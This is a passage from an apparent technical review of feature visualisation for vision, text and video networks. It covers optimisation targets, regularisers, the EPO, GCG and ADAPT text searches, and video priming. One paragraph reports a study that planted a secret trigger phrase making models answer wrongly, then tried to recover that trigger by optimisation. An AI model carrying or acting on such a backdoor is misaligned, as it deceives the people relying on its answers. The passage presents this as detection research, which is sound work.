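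If this is right, the pictures of cats, foxes and cars showed three facets of one feature, and an SAE that separates them would be splitting something the network uses as a unit. The images the neuron doesn't respond to are important evidence, because "V shape" is a broad description and would explain little if it could be stretched to fit anything that activates the neuron. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. Drawn shapes, like Gorton's curves, would make a good test. A plain V on an empty background should activate the neuron, and a cat with a rounded face should activate it much less.

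Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and blames the architecture. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. So an unclear image of a deep neuron may reflect a flaw in an old network more than a limit of feature visualisation, and results from InceptionV1 may not carry over to newer networks.

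Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion but uses a different measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Activation maximisation shows only what activates a unit, so a neuron's visualisations can show a mix of concepts even when its effect on later layers is consistent.

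## Vision transformers

Feature visualisation usually targets convolutional channels, which a vision transformer doesn't have. A vision transformer also processes an image in square patches, which can leave a grid in the optimised images. Researchers have found workable solutions to both problems, but for units inside the network, most of the evidence consists of images that they judged by eye.

### Patches, tokens and blocks

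The standard design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts the image into square patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a matrix. The resulting list of numbers is the patch's token. In ViT-B/16, a common version, patches measure 16 × 16 pixels and tokens have 768 entries. The network adds to each token a position embedding, which is a learned list of numbers that depends on the patch's position. The network usually also has a CLS token, which belongs to no patch and is used to classify the image.

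The tokens pass through 12 blocks, each with two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. Attention can draw on the whole image even in the lowest layers. The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 entries to 3,072, applies GELU (a smooth function that pushes most negative numbers close to zero) and shrinks the result back to 768. Each part adds its output to the token instead of replacing it.

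### What to maximise

The network applies the same weights to every token, much as a convolutional network applies a filter at every position. One entry of a layer, taken across all patches, is therefore the nearest thing to a channel. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, used this as their target and maximised

Σ f_i(p),

where f_i(p) is entry i of the chosen layer at patch p and the sum covers all patches. Zhu and Cangelosi do much the same but sum over all tokens.

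For most features the difference should be small, since a 224 × 224 image gives 196 patch tokens and one CLS token. Ghiasi and colleagues also found that the CLS token matters little before the end of the network. When they kept it out of the first 11 blocks, ViT-B/16 classified 78.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.2% when it was included throughout. The CLS token may matter more in CLIP's transformers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) approximated the feed-forward layers with sparse features and found that the CLS token draws on many earlier layers, while patch tokens depend mostly on the current one.

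Some features would not show up in a sum over patches. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels. The model has four extra tokens called registers, and some features specific to registers capture properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur.

An optimised image may reveal little about a feature that encodes position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes features in early layers that fire on a particular row, column or patch. Much of their activation comes from the position embedding, which the search can't change. Averaging a feature's activation at each position over many photographs easily shows where it fires.

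### The patch grid

The grid has a different cause from the checkerboards of convolutional networks. Patches don't overlap, so every pixel belongs to exactly one of them and none receives extra contributions. Let W be the matrix that turns a patch into a token, and g_p the gradient with respect to the token of patch p. The gradient for the pixels in that patch is then

Wᵀg_p.

Neighbouring pixels share the same g_p only if they are in the same patch, so nothing in this step encourages a line to continue across a patch border. If neighbouring patches have similar gradients, the pattern repeats every 16 pixels.

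Zhu and Cangelosi saw such a grid when they altered photographs to make ViT-B/16 mislabel them. With ResNet50V2, the grid was absent or much weaker. They suggest that the patches may cause it, but their comparison exaggerates the difference between the models. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 5% of the brightness range for the transformer but only 1% for ResNet50V2, and magnified both sets of changes tenfold for display.

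Random shifts should suppress the grid if they cover at least one patch width, because each pixel then passes through every position in a patch. Ghiasi and colleagues shift the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, which is enough even for ViT-B/32, whose patches are 32 pixels wide. However, shifting also makes features tied to the grid harder to see, such as the first-layer detector for L-shaped corners aligned with the patches. If the alignment had to be exact, a given corner would be in the right place for about one shift in 256 with 16-pixel patches.

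### Readable feed-forward features

Ghiasi and colleagues start from random noise and optimise for 400 steps with a weak total variation penalty. Their printed formula adds the penalty to the score, which must be a slip, because they describe the opposite in the text. At each step, they make eight copies of the image and give each a random shift, a ColorShift and random noise on every pixel.

The noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 and falls steadily to zero. The paper calls this Gaussian smoothing. Adding the noise makes the program maximise the average activation over many nearby images, which flattens narrow peaks but does not blur the image itself. As the noise fades, the search can add finer detail. One picture needs 3,200 passes through the network, far fewer than Plug-In Inversion can need, and takes at most 90 seconds on a single graphics card.

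With these settings, entries of the feed-forward layer just after GELU gave recognisable textures, parts and objects. Queries, keys and values gave high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. Visualisations of entries in the attention layers' input were roughly readable in early blocks but not in later ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute this to the layers' widths. If a layer with 768 entries has to represent more than 768 features, each entry will mix several of them, whereas 3,072 entries leave more room. This would also explain the decline with depth if early blocks have fewer features to represent.

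Queries and keys have another explanation, unrelated to width. They affect the network only through their dot product, which stays the same if both are rotated in the same way. For example, the query (3, 1) and the key (1, 2) have a dot product of 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), whose dot product is still 5, but the query's first entry has changed from 3 to −1. A single entry of a query therefore needn't mean anything. GELU, however, acts on each of the 3,072 entries separately, so rotating its input would change what the network computes.

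The feed-forward layer differs from the others in both respects, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A transformer with only 768 feed-forward entries would be a useful test. If its entries still gave clear pictures, width could not be the main reason.

Narrow layers do contain interpretable features, though these need not correspond to single neurons. In blind ratings for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, both the researchers and 16 outsiders found SAE features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers were generally harder to interpret than those in early or late layers. Some seemed to represent the gap between two objects, or a vanishing point.

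### Depth, backgrounds and captions

The optimised pictures for ViT-B/32 progress from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects, as in a convolutional network. This was not guaranteed, because attention gives even the first block access to the whole image. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found a similar progression without optimised pictures, by assigning concept labels to the neurons of vision transformers. The labels were mostly colours and patterns in early layers, and objects in late layers.

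Ghiasi and colleagues show each optimised picture beside the photographs that activate the feature most, with a map of the active patches. One picture from layer 5 looked like gravel, and its top photograph showed a lizard on a gravel road. The map showed that the feature was active on the gravel but not on the lizard, which the photograph alone could not show. The maps no longer locate features in the last block, where attention spreads nearly the same information to every token. The map for a shopping-cart feature in that block was almost uniform, and the final classifier averaged 75.8% accuracy when given a single patch token instead of the CLS token.

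The researchers also noticed that transformers gave better backgrounds than convolutional networks, and they tested whether transformers use backgrounds more effectively. They masked either the object or everything around it and counted how often the right class was among the network's top five:

| Network | Full image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
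| ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The transformers did better than the ResNets when either part of the photograph was missing. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set and the transformers are larger than the ResNets, so the architecture may not be the only cause. Still, a prediction based on a pattern in the visualisations held for the photographs.

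Filtering high frequencies out of the test images also hurt the performance of transformers less than that of ResNets. This is consistent with the excess high-frequency energy in ViT pictures made with the 1/f weights, because a network can classify a photograph without its fine detail and still respond strongly when a search adds such detail.

Ghiasi and colleagues found features in a CLIP transformer, which was trained with captions, that they read as representing morbidity and music. The picture for the morbidity feature, from layer 10, resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated the feature most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. The picture for the music feature showed a disco ball, and its top photographs showed loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. The researchers did not find such features in transformers trained only to classify, but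 they give no counts.

For another CLIP feature, the optimised picture showed a crowd of people, but the photographs showed many copies of all sorts of objects. The feature therefore seems to detect repetition, and the optimised picture alone would have misled viewers. The paper also links some features to parts of speech, such as the phrase "from above" for views from a height, but the examples fit a purely visual feature for high viewpoints equally well.

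### Class pictures and diffuse pictures

Visualising a class output avoids the problem of choosing a target inside the network. Ghiasi and colleagues used Plug-In Inversion to make one picture per ImageNet class from ViT-B/32, and compared these with pictures made using L2 and total variation penalties. On average, a range of classifiers recognised the intended class in 77.0% of the Plug-In Inversion pictures and 35.2% of the others. Every classifier did better on the Plug-In Inversion set except ViT-B/32, which labelled both sets perfectly. Penalties need tuning for each network, so poorly chosen strengths may account for part of the gap. The same Plug-In Inversion settings also worked on transformers fine-tuned on the smaller datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

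MACO's measurements on transformers also cover only class outputs, because Fel and colleagues score each picture against its intended class. MACO beat the 1/f weights on every score for both ViT and FlexiViT. For channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues show pictures but give no scores. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures repetitive and hard to interpret on the large transformer ViT-L/32, so success on one transformer doesn't guarantee success on another.

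Zhu and Cangelosi describe their class pictures from ViT-B/16 as more abstract and diffuse than those from three convolutional networks, without clear boundaries. They discuss only layers 1 to 5 of the network's internal layers. Layers 1 and 2 produced fine dots, lines and stripes, layers 3 and 4 produced more structured groupings, and layer 5 produced complex patterns spread over the whole image. They attribute the diffuse look to attention and suggest that transformers form holistic representations earlier than convolutional networks do.

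Zhu and Cangelosi's method may explain their diffuse pictures more simply than attention does. For inner layers, they maximise entries of the 768-number hidden state, a target similar to the one that failed for Ghiasi and colleagues in deeper blocks. They also optimise Fourier coefficients, apparently without weights, and even 1/f weights leave too much fine detail on a ViT. Plug-In Inversion got coherent objects from similar transformers, so attention does not always produce diffuse pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi's evidence is entirely qualitative, and their transformer has more than three times as many parameters as their largest convolutional network.

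The four approaches differ in almost every choice:

| Method | Target | Coordinates | Augmentations | Layers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasi and colleagues, feed-forward features | one entry after GELU, summed over patches | pixels | shifts, ColorShift, fading noise | all 12 blocks |
| Plug-In Inversion | class probability | pixels, on a growing canvas | shifts, ColorShift | output |
| MACO | logit or channel | phases, with fixed magnitudes | crops, noise | output and four blocks |
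| Zhu and Cangelosi | logit, or one hidden-state entry over all tokens | Fourier coefficients | shifts, scaling, rotation | output and layers 1–5 |

Only the first uses a penalty. No two rows differ in only one column, so comparing their pictures can't show which choice matters most. The best-controlled comparison is between feed-forward entries and queries, keys and values, which used the same network and program and changed only the target.

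### Real patches instead of optimised pictures

Much of the recent work on large transformers shows real images instead of generated ones. *LINE* (2026) illustrates neurons of a DINOv3 transformer, a successor to DINOv2, with text descriptions and the four ImageNet photographs that most activate each neuron. EnergyDPS generates images for DINOv3 features, but has so far been tested only on the convolutional version.

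*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) interprets features of Gemma 3, which takes images and text, using the image–text pairs that activate them most. Gemma 3 condenses an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 256 tokens, so each token represents an area of 56 × 56 pixels on average. The paper calls activations on these tokens opaque and adds heatmaps of where the vision part of the model attends. The heatmaps show where a token's information may have come from, but not necessarily what activated a particular feature.

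Cropping an image around its most active patch can hide what defines a feature. Among 32,000 sparse autoencoder features of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found some that help classification by firing everywhere except on a certain object. A crop would leave out that object, so viewers need the whole photograph with a map of where the feature fires.

In the same DINOv2 study, Fel and colleagues raise a more basic objection to activation maximisation. They hypothesise that a transformer represents a concept as a bounded region of activations, close to a few typical examples, instead of a direction that extends without limit, and they find some supporting signs in the geometry of the tokens. If they are right, a search that keeps raising the activation along a direction could leave the region and produce an image that no longer represents the concept. VITAL would be less exposed to this problem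 because it matches the activations of real images.

It is also unclear how many SAE features have a meaning that a picture could convey. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) warn that some may be internal factors with no simple description. They track features during training without interpreting them, by comparing how strongly each one responds to the same set of images. Features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones, mostly early in training.

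Optimisation is still useful for comparing networks. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of SAE features on the final layers of three transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained with captions) and a ViT classifier. For each shared feature, they used MACO to optimise a separate image for each network. The features included curves, animal haunches and faces in crowds. All three images have the same fixed magnitudes, so any differences must come from the networks or the random starting phases. Repeating each search from several starts would help to separate these two causes.

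## Text transformers

A vision transformer computes its tokens from pixels, so a search can change them gradually. A text transformer takes its tokens from a fixed list of words, word fragments and punctuation marks, with no intermediate values between them. Feature visualisation became practical for text transformers only when researchers used the gradient to choose which tokens to swap, instead of moving along it. They also added a penalty on improbable wording, which has roughly the same role as a frequency penalty for images.

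### Points between words

A text transformer looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned in training. BERT's table has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers. If x is a list of 30,522 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the token's position (a one-hot vector), and E is the table, the token's embedding is xE. Gradient ascent can adjust the numbers in x or in the embedding, but the resulting embedding will almost never match a row of the table. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) contrasts this with images, where a pixel can change gradually from green to red, while there are no words between "green" and "red".

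*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) measured how far from real words such a search ends. The study optimised a one-word input for each of 924 BERT neurons, with no regulariser. The optimised inputs gave an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for each neuron's best real word. The average cosine similarity between an optimised input and the nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". If embeddings pointed in random directions, any vector would have a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest of 30,522 words, so the optimised inputs were no closer to real words than random vectors would be. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

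Baeumel and colleagues conclude that explaining a neuron by its best word captures only about 3% of what the neuron can do. But BERT never receives inputs that fall between words when it processes text, so these inputs may be meaningless noise. The search worked better when the researchers maximised the average activation of the 250 to 450 neurons most important for a given word. The optimised input then seemed to come close in meaning to actual words.

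### Mixtures of words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had already tried to make the search end at real words. Their program represents each position in the text as a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, with weights that add up to one, and gradually forces the mixture towards a single word. The weights are

softmax[(log p + g)/τ],

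where p is the current list of word probabilities, g is random noise and τ is a temperature that falls during the run. Without the noise, dividing by τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results. At τ = 0.1, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 99.4%, 0.6% and 0.01%. The noise, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, makes picking the largest weight equivalent to drawing a word at random according to p.

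They tested this on Imaginet, a small recurrent network trained on about 566,000 photo captions. One half of it predicts the next word and the other predicts what the photo looks like. The optimised five-word texts activated neurons more than the best five-word sequences in the captions. For one neuron in the visual half, the best caption sequence was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48, and the optimised text was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64. The optimised texts for the visual half rarely contained words such as "a" and "and", which suggests that this half doesn't respond to them. The captions couldn't show this, since nearly all of them contain such words. In the word-predicting half, the captions suggested that the neuron for predicting "race" responded to horse racing, while the optimised text also mentioned motorcycles.

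Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same method to BERT with much less success. They started the search from one of the ten sentences that most activated the neuron in a large collection. The search sometimes reached a higher activation (in one run it rose from 0.044 to 0.057), but often ended with a lower one than it started with. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, though still not reliably.

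Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons. In one run, the word that activated the neuron most was "hands", but it had a very low weight in the mixture. As the temperature fell, "hands" dropped out, leaving three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. The gradient measures a word's effect within the current mixture, which can differ greatly from its effect alone. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly but the words with the most similar embeddings did not, so no gradient led towards it.

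The same program worked much better for inversion, where it searched for a sentence that reproduced all of a layer's activations. It recovered many of the original words, especially from early layers, and sometimes replaced a word with a related one, such as "sites" with "venues". As with images, the activations of a whole layer constrain the input far more than the activation of one neuron does.

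### Swapping real tokens

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) uses a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which runs the network only on real tokens, never on mixtures. EPO extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an earlier search method that uses the gradient to decide which token swaps to try.

Let g be the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at one position. Replacing token u with token v should change the objective by about

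g · (e_v − e_u),

where e_u and e_v are the two embeddings. Suppose g = (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 1). A token at (2, 1) has a predicted gain of 2, and one at (1, −2) has a predicted gain of 3. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token at every position. With a vocabulary the size of BERT's, a text of 12 tokens has about 366,000 possible single swaps, far too many to try one by one. But the estimate assumes that the network is linear all the way from one embedding to the other, so the program uses it only to make a shortlist and then measures the real effect of each candidate.

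EPO balances activation against fluency, meaning how natural the text is. For a text t of n tokens, it maximises

f(t) − (λ/n) Σ −log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens),

where f is the activation and p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The average that λ multiplies is the text's cross-entropy, which is high when the wording is improbable. In the experiments, the search went as follows:

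1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, and eight values of λ from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each text, use the gradient to find the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, each with one token swapped for a token from the shortlist.
4. Run all 256 candidates through the network and, for each λ, keep the one with the best score. One candidate can win for several values of λ.
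5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one text and continue from that one.

The restarts help the search escape texts that no single swap can improve. The search often gets stuck on such texts when an important word consists of two tokens, because replacing only one leaves a meaningless fragment. A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron of Pythia-12B, a language model, in detail. It responds strongly to phrases such as "for example". The table shows three optimised texts and their scores for two values of λ:

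| Text | Cross-entropy | Activation | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 | 6.33 | 2.90 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The third text is best when λ is small, and the first is best when λ is above 0.66. The second is never best, because the first is more fluent and also produces a higher activation. The texts that no other text beats on both fluency and activation form a trade-off curve, called a Pareto frontier, which the researcher can follow from natural texts to strange ones.

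### Fluency as a regulariser

The fluency term plays the same role in the objective as a frequency penalty does for images. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, while cross-entropy penalises tokens that are unlikely given the ones before them. The term can be read as a prior equal to the language model's probability for the whole text raised to the power λ/n, where n is the number of tokens. With 12 tokens and λ at most 10, the exponent is at most 0.83, so even the strictest setting favours natural text less strongly than the language model's unmodified probability would.

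Trivial outputs can also score well on both penalties. A uniform grey image has no total variation, and text that repeats one word has low cross-entropy. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on cross-entropy when comparing methods.

A strong fluency penalty can hide real responses, just as smoothing can hide fine stripes. The "example" neuron also responds to misspellings. A text ending in "(For exampl," has an activation of 8.06 and a cross-entropy of 6.85, so with λ = 1 it scores 1.21, which is lower than the first text in the table. Keeping a separate text for each λ makes such responses easier to find.

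The fluency term is learned from data, which makes it closer to an image generator than to total variation. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the network under study and as the model that scored fluency. They report that larger scoring models gave texts that people found easier to understand, though a fluent phrase could then come from the scoring model instead of the neuron. To see which words matter, they replaced each token in turn with 32 alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on the last few tokens, while one in layer 17 also depended on earlier context.

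### Optimised text and dataset text

Researchers usually interpret a language model's neurons by looking at the texts in a large collection that activate them most. The choice of collection affects the interpretation, as it does with photographs. According to Baeumel and colleagues, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that some BERT neurons seemed to represent one concept in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another.

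For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared their optimised texts with the top 64 texts from 500 million tokens of the Pile, the kind of text Pythia learned from. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the Pile's average of 3.7 for texts this short, the optimised texts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher. They also showed that the neuron responds to "exmaple", to the Spanish "ejemplo", and especially to odd combinations such as "ie example, if". The combinations suggest that several phrases each add to the neuron's activation, which would be hard to discover from ordinary text because people rarely write two such phrases together.

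These findings came from 60 runs, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron also responds to many unrelated texts, so a researcher who made only one run could have missed the pattern. For a neuron in layer 3, the search found texts that activated it more strongly than any in the dataset, but they still suggested no clear meaning.

The advantage was also smaller for random directions in the model's activations. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO aligned the activations with a random direction better than any text among 100 million tokens of the Pile. With optimised texts above a cross-entropy of 6 excluded, the best text from the dataset did slightly better than EPO. One pass through a dataset serves thousands of neurons, while EPO needs a new search for each, so EPO takes less compute only when there are few targets.

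### Sparse-autoencoder features

Graham and colleagues tested EPO on 205 SAE features of the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and added two ways to change several tokens at once. In the first, GPT-4o rewrites the current texts every 50 rounds. In the second, every 15 rounds, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the rest, blanks out the others, and has another language model fill in the blanks. Changing several tokens at once let the search make changes that no series of single swaps would have reached.

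They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. For 95.1% of features, plain EPO found a text that activated the feature more than the best dataset text did, and the blank-filling version beat plain EPO for 60%. The upper limit of 9 is generous. Ordinary 12-token texts have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 under Pythia-12B, with a standard deviation of 1.1, although values from different models are not strictly comparable.

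Researchers used some optimised texts to correct their beliefs about a feature. Dataset examples suggested that one feature responded mainly to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. The automatic description of another feature was misleading, because the feature mostly responded to the number "1". GPT-4o was given this description and the top dataset texts, but the texts it wrote activated the feature only weakly.

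Feature visualisation for text still cannot recover long, exact phrases. Graham and colleagues trained models to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase, then maximised the logits of wrong answers to search for it. EPO found the single word "flower" in 5.1% of attempts, and never found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". The logits of wrong answers did not guide the search until the phrase was complete.

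### Is the fluency penalty necessary?

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, question whether feature visualisation needs a fluency penalty. They compared EPO with GCG, which has no such penalty, on 486 SAE features of Gemma 2, judging the texts only by activation. GCG achieved higher activation for 63.2% of features. In *ContextBench*, EPO had beaten GCG for 92.4%, but that comparison excluded most of GCG's texts as unnatural. GCG also had an advantage in the *ADAPT* test because it improved six texts independently, while EPO's six texts tend to become minor variations of one another.

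Cardoso and colleagues also added fluency penalties of four strengths to GCG. Stronger penalties lowered the activations, so the penalty did not help the search get past poor solutions. Three raters, one of them an author, judged texts for 60 features on a scale from 1 to 5. A moderate penalty did not significantly change the ratings. Texts with higher activations got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.65 for plain GCG.

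This differs clearly from images, where unregularised searches produce static that causes enormous activations. One reason may be that every token is already a readable piece of language, so restricting the search to tokens limits it much as a regulariser would. But the raters saw the optimised texts beside an explanation of each feature and its top dataset texts. Their ratings therefore measure how well a text fits a known answer, and people might find the less fluent texts much harder to interpret without that answer.

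ADAPT, the paper's own method, still uses a language model to favour natural text. It builds its starting texts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then alternates at random between gradient-based swaps and swaps based on the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of texts that mostly don't compete with each other, to avoid ending with three versions of the same text. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of features and a higher activation than EPO for 78.6%, and the raters preferred its texts. It also applies a fluency penalty, mainly late in the run, but the choice of starting texts and swaps probably matters more. These choices resemble preconditioning in image methods, since they make natural texts easier to reach without lowering the score of unnatural ones.

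The gradient was a weak guide to which swaps would raise the activation. Cardoso and colleagues found that the successful swaps were spread almost evenly over the gradient's shortlist, although the largest gains were more common near the top. Runs from the same starting text typically differed in their final activation by 20% of the maximum activation in the dataset.

ADAPT can also target two features together. Adding their activations could leave one feature inactive, so the program maximises

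(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10,

where a and b are the two activations. Activations of 8 and 0 score 8, while 4 and 4 score 4,096. For a feature about Marvel films and one about magnets, the search produced a text containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. Some pairs failed, because two features that each need a particular token can't both have it in the same place.

Other recent work optimises text for different purposes. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* describes a search for a feature's label instead of its input. A language model uses the label to predict when the feature is active, and the search adjusts the label until the predictions match the feature's activity. It found one-token labels for features that detect animals, mammals, Chinese text and numbers. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026)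 describes a search for fluent prompts that steer a model away from internal directions for unwanted traits. These prompts reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) more than handwritten prompts did, which shows that optimised text can change a model's behaviour as well as its activations.

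## Video networks

Gradient ascent works on video as it does on images because video, unlike text, has continuous pixel values. But it has to produce a short clip, and a viewer has to interpret how the frames change as well as what they show.

### What time adds

A colour clip of eight frames, each 224 × 224 pixels, has 1,204,224 values, eight times as many as a single image. For a weighted sum, the advantage of an aligned pattern over a random one therefore grows from about 390 times to about 1,100 times, which makes static even more effective. V-JEPA 2, a transformer trained on video, takes 64 frames of 256 × 256 pixels, or about 12.6 million values.

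Motion is also hard to separate from texture. Suppose one pixel in an optimised clip brightens and darkens once every four frames. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels and move 4 pixels per frame would cause this, but so would stripes that repeat every 8 pixels and move 2 pixels per frame, or a motionless lamp that blinks. To tell these apart, a viewer has to follow the pattern across space and time, which is difficult in a noisy clip.

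Ras, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable 3D Convolutional Neural Networks by Learning Temporal Transformations*, tried plain activation maximisation on a version of GoogLeNet that classifies hand gestures. Its filters are three-dimensional, so each covers several frames as well as a patch of the image. The optimised patterns were hard to relate to real objects and showed little visible continuity between frames. In a modified network, they optimised a single frame and repeated it to fill the clip. The resulting images had more structure, probably because there were fewer values to adjust, but were still uninterpretable.

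Their main proposal modifies the network so that each filter starts as a flat pattern, which the network learns to scale, rotate and shift from one frame to the next. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels and three frames then needs 17 numbers instead of 27, and researchers can read its motion directly from these numbers. One channel, for example, had learned to zoom out while moving up and left and rotating anticlockwise. Accuracy on gestures fell from 89.9% to 84.9%, but on UCF101, a collection of clips of 101 human activities, it rose from 58.7% to 63.7%. The method explains only networks built this way, so it doesn't help with ordinary video networks that are already trained.

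### Separate penalties for space and time

Another way to separate appearance from motion is to study a network that receives them as separate inputs. *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?* (Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues, 2018) visualised a two-stream network trained on UCF101. One stream takes colour frames, and the other takes optical flow, the horizontal and vertical movement at each pixel between frames. The streams join at the last convolutional layer, where a single unit can respond to both appearance and motion.

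The program starts both inputs from noise and maximises a channel's activation, minus a penalty on the size of the values and another on roughness. The roughness penalty is

R = Σ [κ(d_h² + d_v²) + χd_t²],

where d_h and d_v are the differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours, and d_t is the difference between the same pixel in successive frames. This is the squared version of total variation. The weight κ controls smoothness within a frame and χ controls smoothness over time. In most of the experiments, Feichtenhofer and colleagues kept κ fixed and set χ for the flow to 10, 5, 1 or 0, which they describe as going from the slowest motion to the fastest.

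Since the flow already records movement, χ penalises changes in movement, not movement itself. The table shows what this means for the horizontal flow at one pixel over four frames:

| Flow | Possible motion | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | a large area moving steadily | 0 |
| 0, 2, 0, 0 | a small object passing | 8 |
| 0, 4, 0, 0 | a small object passing twice as fast | 32 |
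| 2, −2, 2, −2 | shaking | 48 |

A high χ therefore favours steady movement and slow objects, and χ = 0 lets the search use fast, jerky or accelerating motion.

One unit in the layer where the streams join seemed suited to recognising billiards. With a high χ, its pictures showed coloured blobs in the frames and round objects moving in straight lines in the flow. With χ = 0, the flow moved outwards in several directions, like balls scattering after the white ball hits them. The colour frames also changed, although the penalty on them stayed the same. Feichtenhofer and colleagues take this as evidence that the unit responds to particular appearances combined with particular motions.

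The visualisation of a unit that may help to recognise tabla playing depended even more on the smoothing settings. Strong smoothing over space and time gave a skin-coloured blob that moved sideways, perhaps a drummer's head. Without the penalty over time, the frames showed a drum with shapes like hands and arms near it, and the flow oscillated quickly where the hands would strike.

In earlier layers, changing χ altered the speed of the motion but not its direction. For example, one unit's pictures showed blobs moving upwards at every setting, and faster when χ was 0. Feichtenhofer and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to recognise a direction of motion regardless of speed. They state that all these inputs activate the unit strongly, but they don't compare the activations. A unit could respond much more to fast motion than to slow and still produce slow pictures under a strong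 penalty. Playing the same clip at several speeds would be a more direct test.

Visualising the class outputs helped explain some of the network's mistakes. The network classified 15% of the cello videos as violin, and the pictures for these two classes differed mainly in the instrument's orientation. The pictures for brushing teeth and shaving a beard both showed a straight object moving near a face, without the details that distinguish a toothbrush from a razor.

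The network classified videos of people applying eye make-up and applying lipstick correctly more than 90% of the time, even though the two actions look similar. The visualisation for lipstick contained moving eyes. Feichtenhofer and colleagues suggest that the network probably used eye movement to tell the classes apart, since people usually keep their eyes still while applying eye make-up. They could have tested this by freezing the eyes in lipstick videos and checking whether the predictions changed.

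### Priming with a real video

Many video networks process appearance and motion together, so researchers can't put separate penalties on the two inputs. For these networks, Stergiou and Deligiannis (2023), in *Leaping Into Memories*, introduced LEAPS, which borrows information from a real video of the target class. The program starts from eight frames of noise and minimises

L = L_class + L_prime + r(R_coherence + R_diversity),

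where L_class is the usual classification loss and r sets the strength of the last two terms.

The priming term L_prime compares the generated video with the real one, called the stimulus. In every layer, the program averages each channel's activation over all positions and frames, and penalises differences between the two videos' averages. Early layers get more weight than late ones. The averages discard timing, so an event at the start of the stimulus can appear at the end of the generated video.

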